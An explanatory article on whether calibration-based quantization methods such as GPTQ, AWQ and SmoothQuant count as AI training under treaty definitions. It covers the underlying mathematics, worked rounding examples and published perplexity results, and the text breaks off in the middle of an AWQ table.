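# Is calibration-based quantization a form of training? GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant under treaty definitions

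## What is quantization, and why might it count as training?

Quantization means storing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits. Developers of large language models usually quantize them after training, because a model at full precision often needs more memory than a single chip has, and a compressed copy runs on cheaper hardware with little loss of quality. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such compression the standard way to serve language models at low cost. The simplest form of quantization needs only arithmetic on the stored numbers. More accurate methods, such as GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, first run sample text through the model and use what they measure to decide how to change those numbers. Fitting a model to text in this way looks much like training, which matters to anyone drafting a law or treaty that limits how much training AI developers may do.

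### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Weights are also called parameters, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. When text enters the model, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. These intermediate results, called activations, differ from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same. One run from input to output is a forward pass. In a language model, it ends with a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

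Training sets a model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how algorithms adjust these strengths when the model makes mistakes. The loss is a single number that measures how bad those mistakes are, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the goal of training as finding the parameters that minimize it.

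To lower the loss, an algorithm needs the direction in which to move each weight. It computes this with a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the network, multiplying together the effect of each step. Another textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), gives the example of multiplying an input by 3, adding 1 and squaring the result. Suppose the 3 is a weight, the square is the loss and the input is 1. The forward pass gives 4 and then 16. The backward pass gives 8, meaning a tiny rise in the weight raises the loss by eight times as much. Gradient descent then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction, say from 3 to 2.92, and the loss falls to about 15.4. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together in this way, using an enormous body of text.

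Researchers who alter a finished model usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts a test text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability the model gives to the whole text, taken to the Nth root, where N is the number of words. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a language whose only words are three colors. A model that gives each color a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 80% and each other color 10% has a perplexity of 1.89 on a text of four reds and a blue. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on real tasks.

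### Rounding four weights

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so 4-bit quantization replaces every weight with one of sixteen permitted values, which together form the grid. Round-to-nearest (RTN) picks the closest one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write out a common version. For a group of weights and N bits, the spacing of the grid, or scale, is

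scale = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

With 4 bits the divisor is 8. The computer divides each weight by the scale, rounds to a whole number between −8 and 7, and stores that number. Multiplying by the scale recovers an approximate weight. For a group of four weights whose largest is −0.80, the scale is 0.10:

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
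|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.54 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.04 |

None of these errors can exceed half the scale, or 0.05. (Had the largest weight been positive, its integer would have been 8, just off the grid, and the computer would have had to store 7.)

A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, plus the scales. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) put the overhead of the scales at about 0.15 bits per weight for groups of 128 weights, which would be about 1.3 GB for this model. The memory saved determines what hardware a developer has to buy. According to Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, needs two Nvidia GB300 chips with 8-bit weights and one with 4-bit weights. Smaller weights also speed up text generation,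 because the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Frantar and colleagues ran a 175-billion-parameter model at 3 bits on one chip, about 3.25 times faster than the 16-bit original on five chips.

### Where rounding breaks down

Rounding to 8 bits barely degrades a model, but rounding to 4 bits does visible harm, and going lower can make it unusable. The figures below are perplexities on WikiText2, a standard test text. Frantar and colleagues measured OPT-175B, a model that Meta released in 2022. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the later figures, for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text.

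| Weights | OPT-175B (Frantar and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 8.34 | 6.99 |
| 8 bits, RTN | – | 7.00 |
| 4 bits, RTN | 10.54 | 9.90 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | – | 7.73 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 8.37 | 7.63 |
| 3 bits, RTN | about 7,300 | – |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 8.68 | – |
| 2 bits, RTN | – | about 9.3 million |
| 2 bits, GPTQ | – | about 4,750 |

After rounding to 4 bits, OPT-175B predicts text worse than the unrounded 13-billion-parameter OPT model, which scores 10.13. The damage also varies erratically between models. Zheng and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding worsened Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 6.38 to 14.0, much worse than the smaller Qwen model in the table. They suspect that more thorough training leaves a model with less redundancy and so less tolerance for coarse weights, though they did not test this directly. At 2 bits, Qwen3-14B-Base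 is unusable even with GPTQ.

Outliers, which are weights far larger than their neighbors, are one source of the problem. *CafeQ* (Singh, Diggavi and Suresh, 2025) attributes large rounding errors to them. If the −0.80 in the example had been −8.0, the scale would be 1.0, so 0.34 and 0.13 would both round to zero and 0.54 would round to 1.

Errors also add up, because a layer's output is a sum of weights times inputs. Li and colleagues point out that rounding each weight separately doesn't account for how the errors combine. In the example, three of the four weights came out too low, so if all four inputs are 1, the output is 0.10 instead of 0.21. Rounding the first weight, 0.34, up to 0.40 instead of down to 0.30 increases its own error from 0.04 to 0.06, but brings the output to 0.20.

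That fix works only for those inputs. If the fourth input is −1, the correct output is −0.87. Plain rounding gives −0.90 and the altered weights give −0.80, so plain rounding is more accurate. The best grid value for a weight depends on the activations that reach the layer, and the simplest way to observe them is to run text through the model.

### Calibration data and two kinds of quantization

Engineers call this text calibration data, a small sample of inputs that they run through a finished model to guide its quantization. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all, drawn at random from a collection of web pages. Most methods then take one layer at a time and look for grid values that keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data close to the originals. The squared difference between the old and new outputs is the layer reconstruction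 error. With all four inputs at 1, this error is 0.0121 for the rounded weights above and 0.0001 for the altered ones.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) quantizes a finished model without resuming its training. RTN, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant are all PTQ methods. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains a model by gradient descent, including the backward pass, and simulates quantized weights during the forward pass.

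In "post-training quantization" (PTQ), "post-training" means that training has finished. In much writing on AI policy, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "post-training" is the second stage of training, in which developers refine a model with further examples or with rewards for good outputs. A reader who knows only the policy sense could assume from the name that PTQ is a kind of training, but the name is not evidence either way.

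### The problem for a treaty

A treaty that limits AI training has to define training. An obvious test is whether the weights have changed, since training changes them and ordinary use does not, but quantization would also count as training under this test. In a group of 128 weights, the one that sets the scale may keep its value, but nearly all the others change. This happens even with round-to-nearest (RTN), which amounts to division and rounding. A definition that covers RTN would also cover converting a file to a smaller format.

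A drafter could ask instead whether data shaped the new weights, or whether the procedure searched for weights that keep some measure of error low. RTN uses no data and treats each weight separately, so it counts as conversion. GPTQ is much harder to classify because it measures error on a body of text and picks weights that keep that error low. This closely resembles the textbook goal of training, which is to find the parameters that minimize a loss. GPTQ differs in that it makes no backward pass through the network and tries to reproduce outputs that come from the model itself.

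A quantization method can also optimize an objective without using data. Singh and colleagues optimize the rounding without calibration data by minimizing a proxy for the error. For Google's Gemma 2 9B at 3 bits, this raised the average benchmark score from 52.0 to 60.6, and they report results comparable to GPTQ's. A treaty that defined training by the use of data would cover GPTQ but not their method, although the two do the same job about equally well.

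Engineers do not regard any of this as training. Lin and colleagues describe PTQ as "usually training-free", and *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the wide adoption of such methods to their "training-free property", which it contrasts with QAT. But someone reading a treaty literally could argue that optimizing weights on data is training. They could cite the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which extends the definition of a training run beyond gradient descent to "other search/learning methods".

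The disagreement affects a lot of routine work. Li and colleagues cite a count of more than 90 openly downloadable models with over 10 billion parameters released between October 2025 and September 2026. Quantizing each of them at the four levels of precision they studied would take over 360 recipes. On the literal reading, every recipe that fits weights to calibration data would involve a training run, whatever its size. On the engineers' reading, none would, but the exemption would need its own boundary, because some methods called PTQ use gradient descent to choose how to round.

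## How does GPTQ use calibration data to choose weights?

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After rounding each column, it shifts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. The calibration data determines the size and direction of each shift. Researchers first worked out the underlying mathematics more than thirty years ago for deleting weights.

### From deleting weights to rounding them

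In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla looked for weights they could remove from a trained network with the least harm. A trained network sits near a minimum of its loss, so changing a weight makes the loss rise, and the second derivative measures how steeply. They estimated the rise from deleting a weight as half its second derivative times the square of the weight. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its second derivative is large enough. In a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits, they deleted about 60% of the parameters and retrained the rest, and the error hardly changed.

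The second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. An off-diagonal entry measures how much changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. For the digit network, the matrix would have had about 6.5 million entries, so Le Cun and colleagues computed only the diagonal and so treated each weight as independent of the rest.

Four years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole matrix. It included the interactions between weights, so they could calculate how to adjust the other weights to make up for a deletion, "without the need for gradient descent or other incremental retraining". They named the method Optimal Brain Surgeon and tried it on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the case they illustrate, deleting either the smallest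 weight or the one that Optimal Brain Damage selected ruined the network, and retraining could not repair it. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight, adjusted the other eight and kept the error at zero.

Hassibi and Stork also noted that the same method could fix a weight at any constant, not only at zero. Rounding fixes a weight at a grid value, so the method applies to it too. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, 2022) extended the method to quantization, using a trained model and a little calibration data, without retraining. The resulting algorithm, Optimal Brain Quantization (OBQ), took about an hour to quantize an image-recognition network with 25 million parameters. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs to a layer, which makes it too slow for models with billions of parameters. GPTQ, introduced later in 2022, is OBQ with a series of changes that make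 it more than a thousand times faster.

### The objective for one layer

Call a layer's weight matrix W. Each row of W holds the weights behind one output, and each column holds the weights that multiply one input. A second matrix, X, holds the activations that reach the layer when the calibration text runs through the model, with one row for each input and one column for each token. GPTQ looks for a matrix Ŵ that solves

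minimize ||WX − ŴX||², with every entry of Ŵ on the grid

GPTQ is designed to minimize the layer reconstruction error. Keeping the original weights (Ŵ = W) would give an error of zero, the lowest possible, so GPTQ changes them only because the quantized weights must lie on the grid.

Each row of W contributes its own share of the error, so GPTQ can treat the rows separately. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes to the weights in one row, then

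error = sum over all pairs i, j of dᵢ × dⱼ × (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ

Here XXᵀ is the matrix X multiplied by its own transpose. Its diagonal entries are the sums, over all calibration tokens, of each input squared. The entry for two different inputs is the sum of their products, which is large and positive if the two tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Differentiating the error twice gives the Hessian:

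H = 2XXᵀ

No weight appears in this formula. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, and it is the same for every row.

For a given layer, GPTQ uses the calibration text only through this one matrix, the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs has a Hessian of about 16.8 million entries, whether the sample contains a thousand tokens or a billion. Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, notes that in practice one accumulates XXᵀ instead of storing X, because there are usually far more tokens than inputs. The computer can discard a token's activations once it has added their products to the total.

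### A row with two weights

Suppose a row has two weights, both 0.4, and the grid consists of the whole numbers. The calibration data gives

XXᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Two tokens are enough to produce this matrix. On the first, both inputs are 0.975. On the second, they are 0.224 and −0.224.

Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0. Each changes by −0.4, so the error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608. The two inputs usually move together, so the rounding errors reinforce each other.

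GPTQ begins in the same way and rounds the first weight to 0. Before it rounds the second, it works out which change d₂ would best make up for the damage. With d₁ = −0.4, the error is

0.16 − 0.72 × d₂ + d₂²

This is smallest at d₂ = 0.36, so the second weight moves from 0.4 to 0.76. GPTQ then rounds it to 1. The final changes to the weights are −0.4 and +0.6, and the error is 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.432 = 0.088, about a seventh of the error from plain rounding. No other pair of whole numbers gives a smaller error on this data.

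With different calibration data the same two weights come out differently:

| Off-diagonal entry of XXᵀ | Second weight after the shift | Integers stored by GPTQ | Error, GPTQ | Error, RTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0, 1 | 0.088 | 0.608 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0, 0 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| −0.9 | 0.04 | 0, 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

If the inputs are unrelated, changing the second weight cannot make up for an error in the first, and GPTQ gives the same result as RTN. If the inputs move in opposite directions, the two rounding errors largely cancel without any adjustment. The integers stored in the file therefore depend on the calibration data. They also depend on the order in which GPTQ rounds the weights. If GPTQ had started with the second weight in the first case, it would have stored 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, with the same error.

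For a row with many weights, the best change to all the remaining weights after rounding weight q is

change = −(w_q − rounded w_q) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian for the weights not yet rounded. In the example, H⁻¹ is [[2.63, −2.37], [−2.37, 2.63]]. Dividing −2.37 by 2.63 gives −0.9, and multiplying that by −0.4 gives the same shift of 0.36. This is the formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon, with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight.

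### From one row to a whole model

A language model is a stack of similar units called Transformer blocks. In OPT, the family of models on which Frantar and colleagues did much of their testing, each block contains six weight matrices to quantize. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the 128 calibration passages through the first Transformer block and add up XXᵀ for each of its layers.
2. Round the first column of a layer's weight matrix, which holds one weight from every row.
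3. Use the formula above to spread each row's rounding error over the columns not yet rounded.
4. Go on to the next column, and repeat until the whole matrix is on the grid.
5. When all the layers in the block are done, run the sample through the quantized block, and use its outputs as inputs to the next one.

Most of GPTQ's speed comes from rounding every row in the same order. OBQ chooses a separate order for each row, always rounding next the weight that adds the least error. Each row therefore needs its own inverse Hessian, which must be updated after every weight. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well, especially in large layers. They suspect that OBQ leaves the weights that add the most error until the end, when few unrounded weights remain to compensate. With a fixed order, all rows share one inverse Hessian, which needs only one update per column. A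 layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs then needs 4,096 updates instead of 16.8 million. On two small language models, GPTQ matched OBQ at 4 bits and slightly beat it at 3 bits, in under a minute instead of about an hour.

A second change reduces the time spent on memory access. Spreading an error over a huge matrix takes only a few operations per entry, so the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers. How a column is rounded depends only on the corrections to that column, so corrections to distant columns can wait. GPTQ therefore works through 128 columns at a time, updating only those, and then applies the postponed corrections to the rest of the matrix at once. (The 128 columns are unrelated to the 128 passages of text.) The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but very large models take about a tenth of the time.

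GPTQ needs the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if two inputs always move together or if the sample has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs. To avoid this problem, GPTQ uses damping, which adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. Frantar and colleagues used 1% of the average diagonal value. Birnick shows that damping is equivalent to adding artificial samples to the calibration data, each with a single active input. Because no two inputs are active together in these samples, they weaken the correlations that GPTQ uses, and with enough damping the best answer is plain rounding. In the two-weight example, damping of 1% reduces the shift from 0.36 to 0.356, which doesn't change the stored weights. Damping above 260% would reduce the shift to less than 0.1, and GPTQ would store 0 and 0.

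Damping alone was enough for small models. In models with more than a few billion parameters, numerical errors built up as the computer repeatedly updated the inverse. In at least a few layers, the matrix then almost always lost a property that the formula relies on, and GPTQ made large updates to the remaining weights in the wrong direction. To prevent this, GPTQ also uses a Cholesky decomposition, a numerically stable way of writing a matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. The triangular matrix contains every row of the inverse that the later steps will need. The computer can calculate it in advance because neither the Hessian nor the order of columns depends on the rounding results. The calibration data therefore determines how rounding errors will spread within a layer before GPTQ rounds any of its weights.

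Step 5 accounts for the fact that quantizing the first block changes its outputs, so the second block of the finished model receives slightly different inputs from those in the original model. Frantar and colleagues found that collecting inputs from the partly quantized model brought noticeable improvements with negligible extra computation. The step also means that only one block at a time has to be in the chip's memory.

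The procedure still doesn't correct errors from earlier layers. It compares WX with ŴX, using the altered inputs in both, so it tries to match the original layer's output on slightly wrong inputs. Birnick argues that the target should be the original layer's output on the original inputs, and points to Qronos, a later algorithm that uses this target and gives better results.

### Why GPTQ needs no backward pass

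GPTQ needs no backward pass because it measures error at the output of the layer being quantized. The derivative of that output with respect to a weight is the weight's input, so the second derivatives of the error are products of inputs that the forward pass has already computed. In ordinary training, a weight affects the final loss only through later layers, so computing its effect requires a backward pass. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon also used the error of the whole network, so both had to carry derivatives back through its layers.

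GPTQ also has no counterpart to the many small steps of gradient descent. Because the layer's error is a quadratic function of the weights, the formula jumps straight to the best correction. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G2PTQ*, attribute the efficiency of GPTQ to the fact that it needs only a single forward pass to estimate its Hessians. (Step 5 adds a second run through each block.)

GPTQ nevertheless changes the weights a good deal before rounding them. In a layer with 4,096 columns, a weight in the last column receives up to 4,095 corrections before it is rounded, all of which depend on the calibration data. A treaty that covered any procedure that adjusts weights using derivatives of an error would therefore include GPTQ, even though GPTQ has no backward pass.

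### What GPTQ achieved in 2022

Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in 4.2 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory. They compare this with a method that used gradient descent to train each layer to imitate the original. That method took about three hours for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At that rate, it would take several hundred hours for a model with 175 billion.

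The table gives perplexities on WikiText2 for five of the nine OPT models. The calibration passages did not come from WikiText2, so GPTQ had not fitted the weights to the test text.

| OPT model | Original | 4 bits, RTN | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, RTN | 3 bits, GPTQ | Time for GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.65 | 37.28 | 31.12 | about 1,300 | 53.85 | – |
| 1.3 billion | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | about 13,000 | 20.97 | – |
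| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | about 3,400 | 11.61 | 21 minutes |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | about 6,100 | 14.16 | 1.6 hours |
| 175 billion | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | about 7,300 | 8.68 | 4.2 hours |

Plain rounding to 3 bits made every model in the table unusable. GPTQ's results were closest to the original's on the largest model. Smaller models generally degraded more, but the 66-billion-parameter model was an exception. Frantar and colleagues found many dead units in its early layers, which may make it harder to compress. The perplexity of BLOOM-176B, another open model, rose from 8.11 to 8.64 at 3 bits with GPTQ and to 571 with plain rounding.

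Giving each group of 128 weights its own scale lowered the perplexity of the 3-bit OPT-175B further, from 8.68 to 8.45. With groups of 32 weights, even a 2-bit version reached 8.94. Earlier post-training methods had kept models of this size accurate only at 8 bits.

### GPTQ as a lattice algorithm

The 2022 paper justified GPTQ by its results but did not explain why rounding one column after another, without going back, should give a good answer for the whole layer. In 2025, Birnick and, independently, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, published proofs linking GPTQ to an algorithm that László Babai had published in 1986.

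Babai's algorithm deals with lattices. A lattice is the set of points reachable from the origin by adding whole-number multiples of certain fixed arrows. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. Solving it exactly is intractable in general when there are many arrows, so mathematicians have developed fast methods that find a fairly close point.

Quantizing a row of weights is a problem of this kind. Each input gives one arrow, whose coordinates are the values of that input on the calibration tokens. In the two-weight example, the arrows are (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224), which point in nearly the same direction. The target is (0.78, 0), the outputs of the original weights, 0.4 and 0.4. Whole-number weights can only produce outputs on the lattice. The layer reconstruction error is the squared distance between the chosen lattice point and the target.

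Babai's method cuts the lattice into parallel slices and picks one slice at a time. In two dimensions the slices are lines, one for each value of the first integer. The target lies four tenths of the way from line 0 to line 1, so the algorithm picks line 0. It then finds the point on that line closest to the target. That point lies 0.76 of the way along the second arrow, the same value GPTQ's formula gave the second weight. The nearest lattice point on the line is at 1, so the algorithm picks that point.

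Chen et al. and Birnick prove that the two algorithms always produce the same integers if they take the inputs in the same order. As usually written, GPTQ starts with the first column and Babai's algorithm with the last, so one of them has to run in reverse. The equivalence holds for Babai's algorithm without basis reduction, a step that mathematicians usually run first to replace the arrows with shorter and more nearly perpendicular ones for the same lattice. GPTQ has no such step.

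The proofs give GPTQ a guarantee that Babai's algorithm already had. At each step, the target lies at most half a spacing away from the nearest slice. The steps are at right angles to each other, so the squared distances add up:

error ≤ ¼ × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ to sₙ are the spacings between slices at each step. In the example, the lines are 0.436 apart and the points along a line are 1 apart, so the bound is ¼ × (0.19 + 1) = 0.2975. GPTQ's error of 0.088 is well within it, and it would stay within it for any other pair of starting weights. Plain rounding has no such protection. Its error here is 0.608, and with both weights just under 0.5 it would be 0.95. Chen and colleagues also show that GPTQ's expected error is a third of the bound if the grid is fine enough for the weights to be spread evenly between grid points.

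The guarantee assumes that a weight can take any whole number, but a 4-bit grid has only sixteen values. The largest weight in a group already sits at the edge of the grid, and a correction can push it past the edge. GPTQ then clips it to the nearest available value, and the error can exceed the bound, although GPTQ remains equivalent to Babai's algorithm. A larger scale would prevent clipping, but it would also widen the gaps between grid values and so raise the bound. Even when the bound holds, it limits only the error in one layer's outputs on the calibration data, not the error of the whole model or the error on other text.

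Chen and colleagues used the result to design versions of GPTQ that never clip. One stores the few weights that overflow the grid separately. Another allows any whole number and saves space by giving the most common ones the shortest codes. On the model Qwen3-8B, this second version had lower perplexity than the original GPTQ at a similar average number of bits. The no-clipping condition may also matter less on recent hardware. Two of the newest 4-bit formats give each group of 16 or 32 weights its own scale, and with groups that small, nothing usually overflows at the best scale.

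The bound also depends on the order in which GPTQ quantizes the columns. Finding the best order is intractable, but starting with the inputs that have the largest diagonal entries in the Hessian gives most of the benefit. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) derives error bounds for GPTQ and Qronos that depend explicitly on the calibration data and the amount of damping.

These results clarify whether GPTQ falls under the "other search/learning methods" in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. GPTQ addresses a search problem in the mathematical sense, with an enormous number of candidate solutions, but it hardly searches. It follows one path through the candidates, rounds each weight once and never compares two complete solutions.

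### GPTQ among the methods of 2026

Liu and colleagues call GPTQ and its variants the de facto standard for post-training quantization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *REAL-Q* that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two common programs for running language models, both support GPTQ's column-by-column procedure. But GPTQ is no longer the most accurate method. Liu and colleagues compared several of its successors on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Their figures are average perplexities, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones for WikiText2 alone.

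| Method | Backward pass? | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (16 bits) | – | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| RTN | no | 4.77 | 23.77 | about 1.5 million |
| GPTQ | no | 4.33 | 4.99 | 18.11 |
| GPTAQ | no | 4.30 | 4.87 | 12.60 |
| GuidedQuant | yes | 4.29 | 4.83 | 13.03 |
| G2PTQ, slower version | yes | 4.27 | 4.75 | 9.18 |

GPTAQ adds a correction to GPTQ for errors from earlier layers, which addresses the weakness Birnick describes. The last two methods use gradients to account for effects beyond the single layer. All the methods in this comparison also used newer techniques, such as rotating the weights and activations to spread out their outliers.

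Without that help, GPTQ does much worse at 2 bits. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 792 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, against 4.88 for the original. They suspect that GPTQ moves the weights too far to fit a small sample, so they add a penalty for moving away from the original values. In its simplest form, the penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ, as damping does. This lowered the perplexity to 190, and a version that weights the penalty by each input's importance lowered it to 118, but both are still far too high for a usable model. At 3 bits, the simple penalty helped most models but made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worse.

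GPTQ does not always beat AWQ. Zheng and colleagues found GPTQ slightly ahead on Qwen3-8B-Base at 4 bits, but Zhao and colleagues found AWQ ahead on seven of the eight models they tested. The gap was widest on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where GPTQ scored 8.86 and AWQ 6.80 (lower is better), compared with 6.09 for the original model. Zhao and colleagues ran GPTQ without reordering the columns, which probably hurt its scores.

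GPTQ's main limitation is that its objective treats every output of a layer as equally important, although some outputs affect the model's predictions far more than others. The real aim is to keep the model's predicted probabilities the same. For a small Qwen3 model, Zhang and colleagues compared the direction in which the weights should move to improve GPTQ's objective with the direction that would better preserve those probabilities, and found the two almost unrelated. Quantization can therefore match each layer's outputs closely and still do little for the model as a whole, which is why the most accurate of the newer methods have gone back to using gradients.

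Those methods take more time and memory. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report 0.43 hours and 4.6 GB of memory for GPTQ, against 2.24 hours and 12.5 GB for the slower version of G2PTQ. In their Llama 3 results, the extra computation improves perplexity by 0.06 at 4 bits and by about 9 at 2 bits. If a treaty exempted only methods without a backward pass, developers would therefore lose little accuracy at 4 bits but a great deal at 2 bits.

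## How do SmoothQuant and AWQ use activation statistics?

SmoothQuant and AWQ use much less information from the calibration text than GPTQ does. They measure the size of the activations at each of a layer's inputs, rescale the weights accordingly, and then round to nearest.

### Outlier channels

Each input to a layer, called a channel, has its own column of weights. In large language models, a few channels carry activations far larger than the rest. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin et al., 2023) reports outliers about 100 times larger than most other activations and finds that they stay in the same channels from one token to the next.

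Outliers cause the most trouble when developers quantize activations as well as weights. With GPTQ, the chip converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. If weights and activations are both 8-bit whole numbers, the chip can multiply them directly, which is nearly twice as fast. The activations then need their own grid, and the largest activation sets its scale. Eight bits give 256 values, so a channel whose activations peak at a hundredth of the overall maximum can use only two or three of them.

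On OPT-66B, a single scale for all of a layer's activations cut average accuracy on four benchmarks from 69.5% to 33.1%. Giving each token its own scale didn't help (32.9%), because every token has the same outlier channels. Giving each channel its own scale kept accuracy at 69.4%, but only in a simulation. A real chip adds up the products from all the channels before it applies any scale, so it can't use a different scale for each channel.

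Outliers remain common in newer models, though their size varies widely. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 models had activations above 100 that were also more than 1,000 times the median for their token. The largest activation in Google's Gemma 3 27B was close to 700,000, while the peaks in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were mostly in the hundreds.

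### SmoothQuant's rule

SmoothQuant divides the activations in each channel by a number and multiplies that channel's weights by the same number. The number for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

Here max|X_j| is the largest activation in the channel on the calibration text, max|W_j| is the largest weight in the channel's column, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The developer can usually build the division into the parameters of the preceding layer, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

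Suppose a layer has two channels, whose largest activations on the calibration text are 64 and 1. Both weights are 1. With α at 0.5, s₁ is the square root of 64/1, or 8, and s₂ is 1. Now a token arrives with activations of 64 and 0.2:

| | Activations | Weights | Exact output | Output after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 64.2 | 64.00 |
| Smoothed | 8, 0.2 | 8, 1 | 64.2 | 64.19 |

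Smoothing doesn't change the exact output, because 8 × 8 equals 64 × 1, but it reduces the rounding error in the activations. In the original layer, the activations' grid has steps of about 0.5, so the 0.2 rounds to zero. After smoothing, the steps are about 0.06, and the 0.2 becomes 0.19. Smoothing also adds a small error to the weights. Both were exactly on the grid before, but now the second one rounds to 1.008. Losing the 0.2 hardly matters in this example, but a real layer has thousands of ordinary channels, and a single outlier can make most of them round to zero.

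The setting α determines how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. When α is 1, all the activation channels have the same maximum, and the outliers reappear in the weights. On OPT-175B, only values between about 0.4 and 0.6 preserved accuracy. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for the OPT and BLOOM models, 0.75 for GLM-130B, whose outliers are more severe, and 0.8 to 0.9 for Meta's Llama models. They chose one α for a whole model by hand, based on a quick trial of several values on held-out text.

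The other measurements come from 512 random sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The fastest version of SmoothQuant also uses these sentences to set the scales for rounding activations. With that version, OPT-175B averaged 66.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for the original model and 35.5% with plain 8-bit rounding. BLOOM-176B lost 0.8 points, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to differences between the calibration sentences and the test texts. A 530-billion-parameter model kept its average score of 73.1% and ran on 8 chips instead of 16, at about the same speed. On smaller models, SmoothQuant was up to 1.56 times faster than 16-bit arithmetic.

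Later tests at 8 bits also show small losses. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested SmoothQuant on models that work through problems at length before answering. The method raised one model's average benchmark score by 1.0 point and lowered another's by 1.6.

SmoothQuant helps less at 4 bits. *OCGQuant* (Yao, Li et al., 2026) tested it with NVFP4, a recent Nvidia format that gives each group of 16 values its own scale, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the 15 other values in its group. On Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothQuant lowered perplexity only slightly, from 6.95 with plain rounding to 6.88, compared with 6.24 for the original model. On Qwen3-8B, it was slightly worse than plain rounding (10.10 against 10.07).

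### How AWQ protects important weights

AWQ quantizes only the weights, usually to 3 or 4 bits. It nevertheless uses activations to decide which weights need the most protection. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but left 1% of the channels in each layer at 16 bits. Perplexity depended heavily on how they picked that 1%:

| Channels left at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.54 |
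| 1%, at random | 24.23 |
| 1%, with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| 1%, with the largest activations | 11.39 |
| All (original model) | 10.86 |

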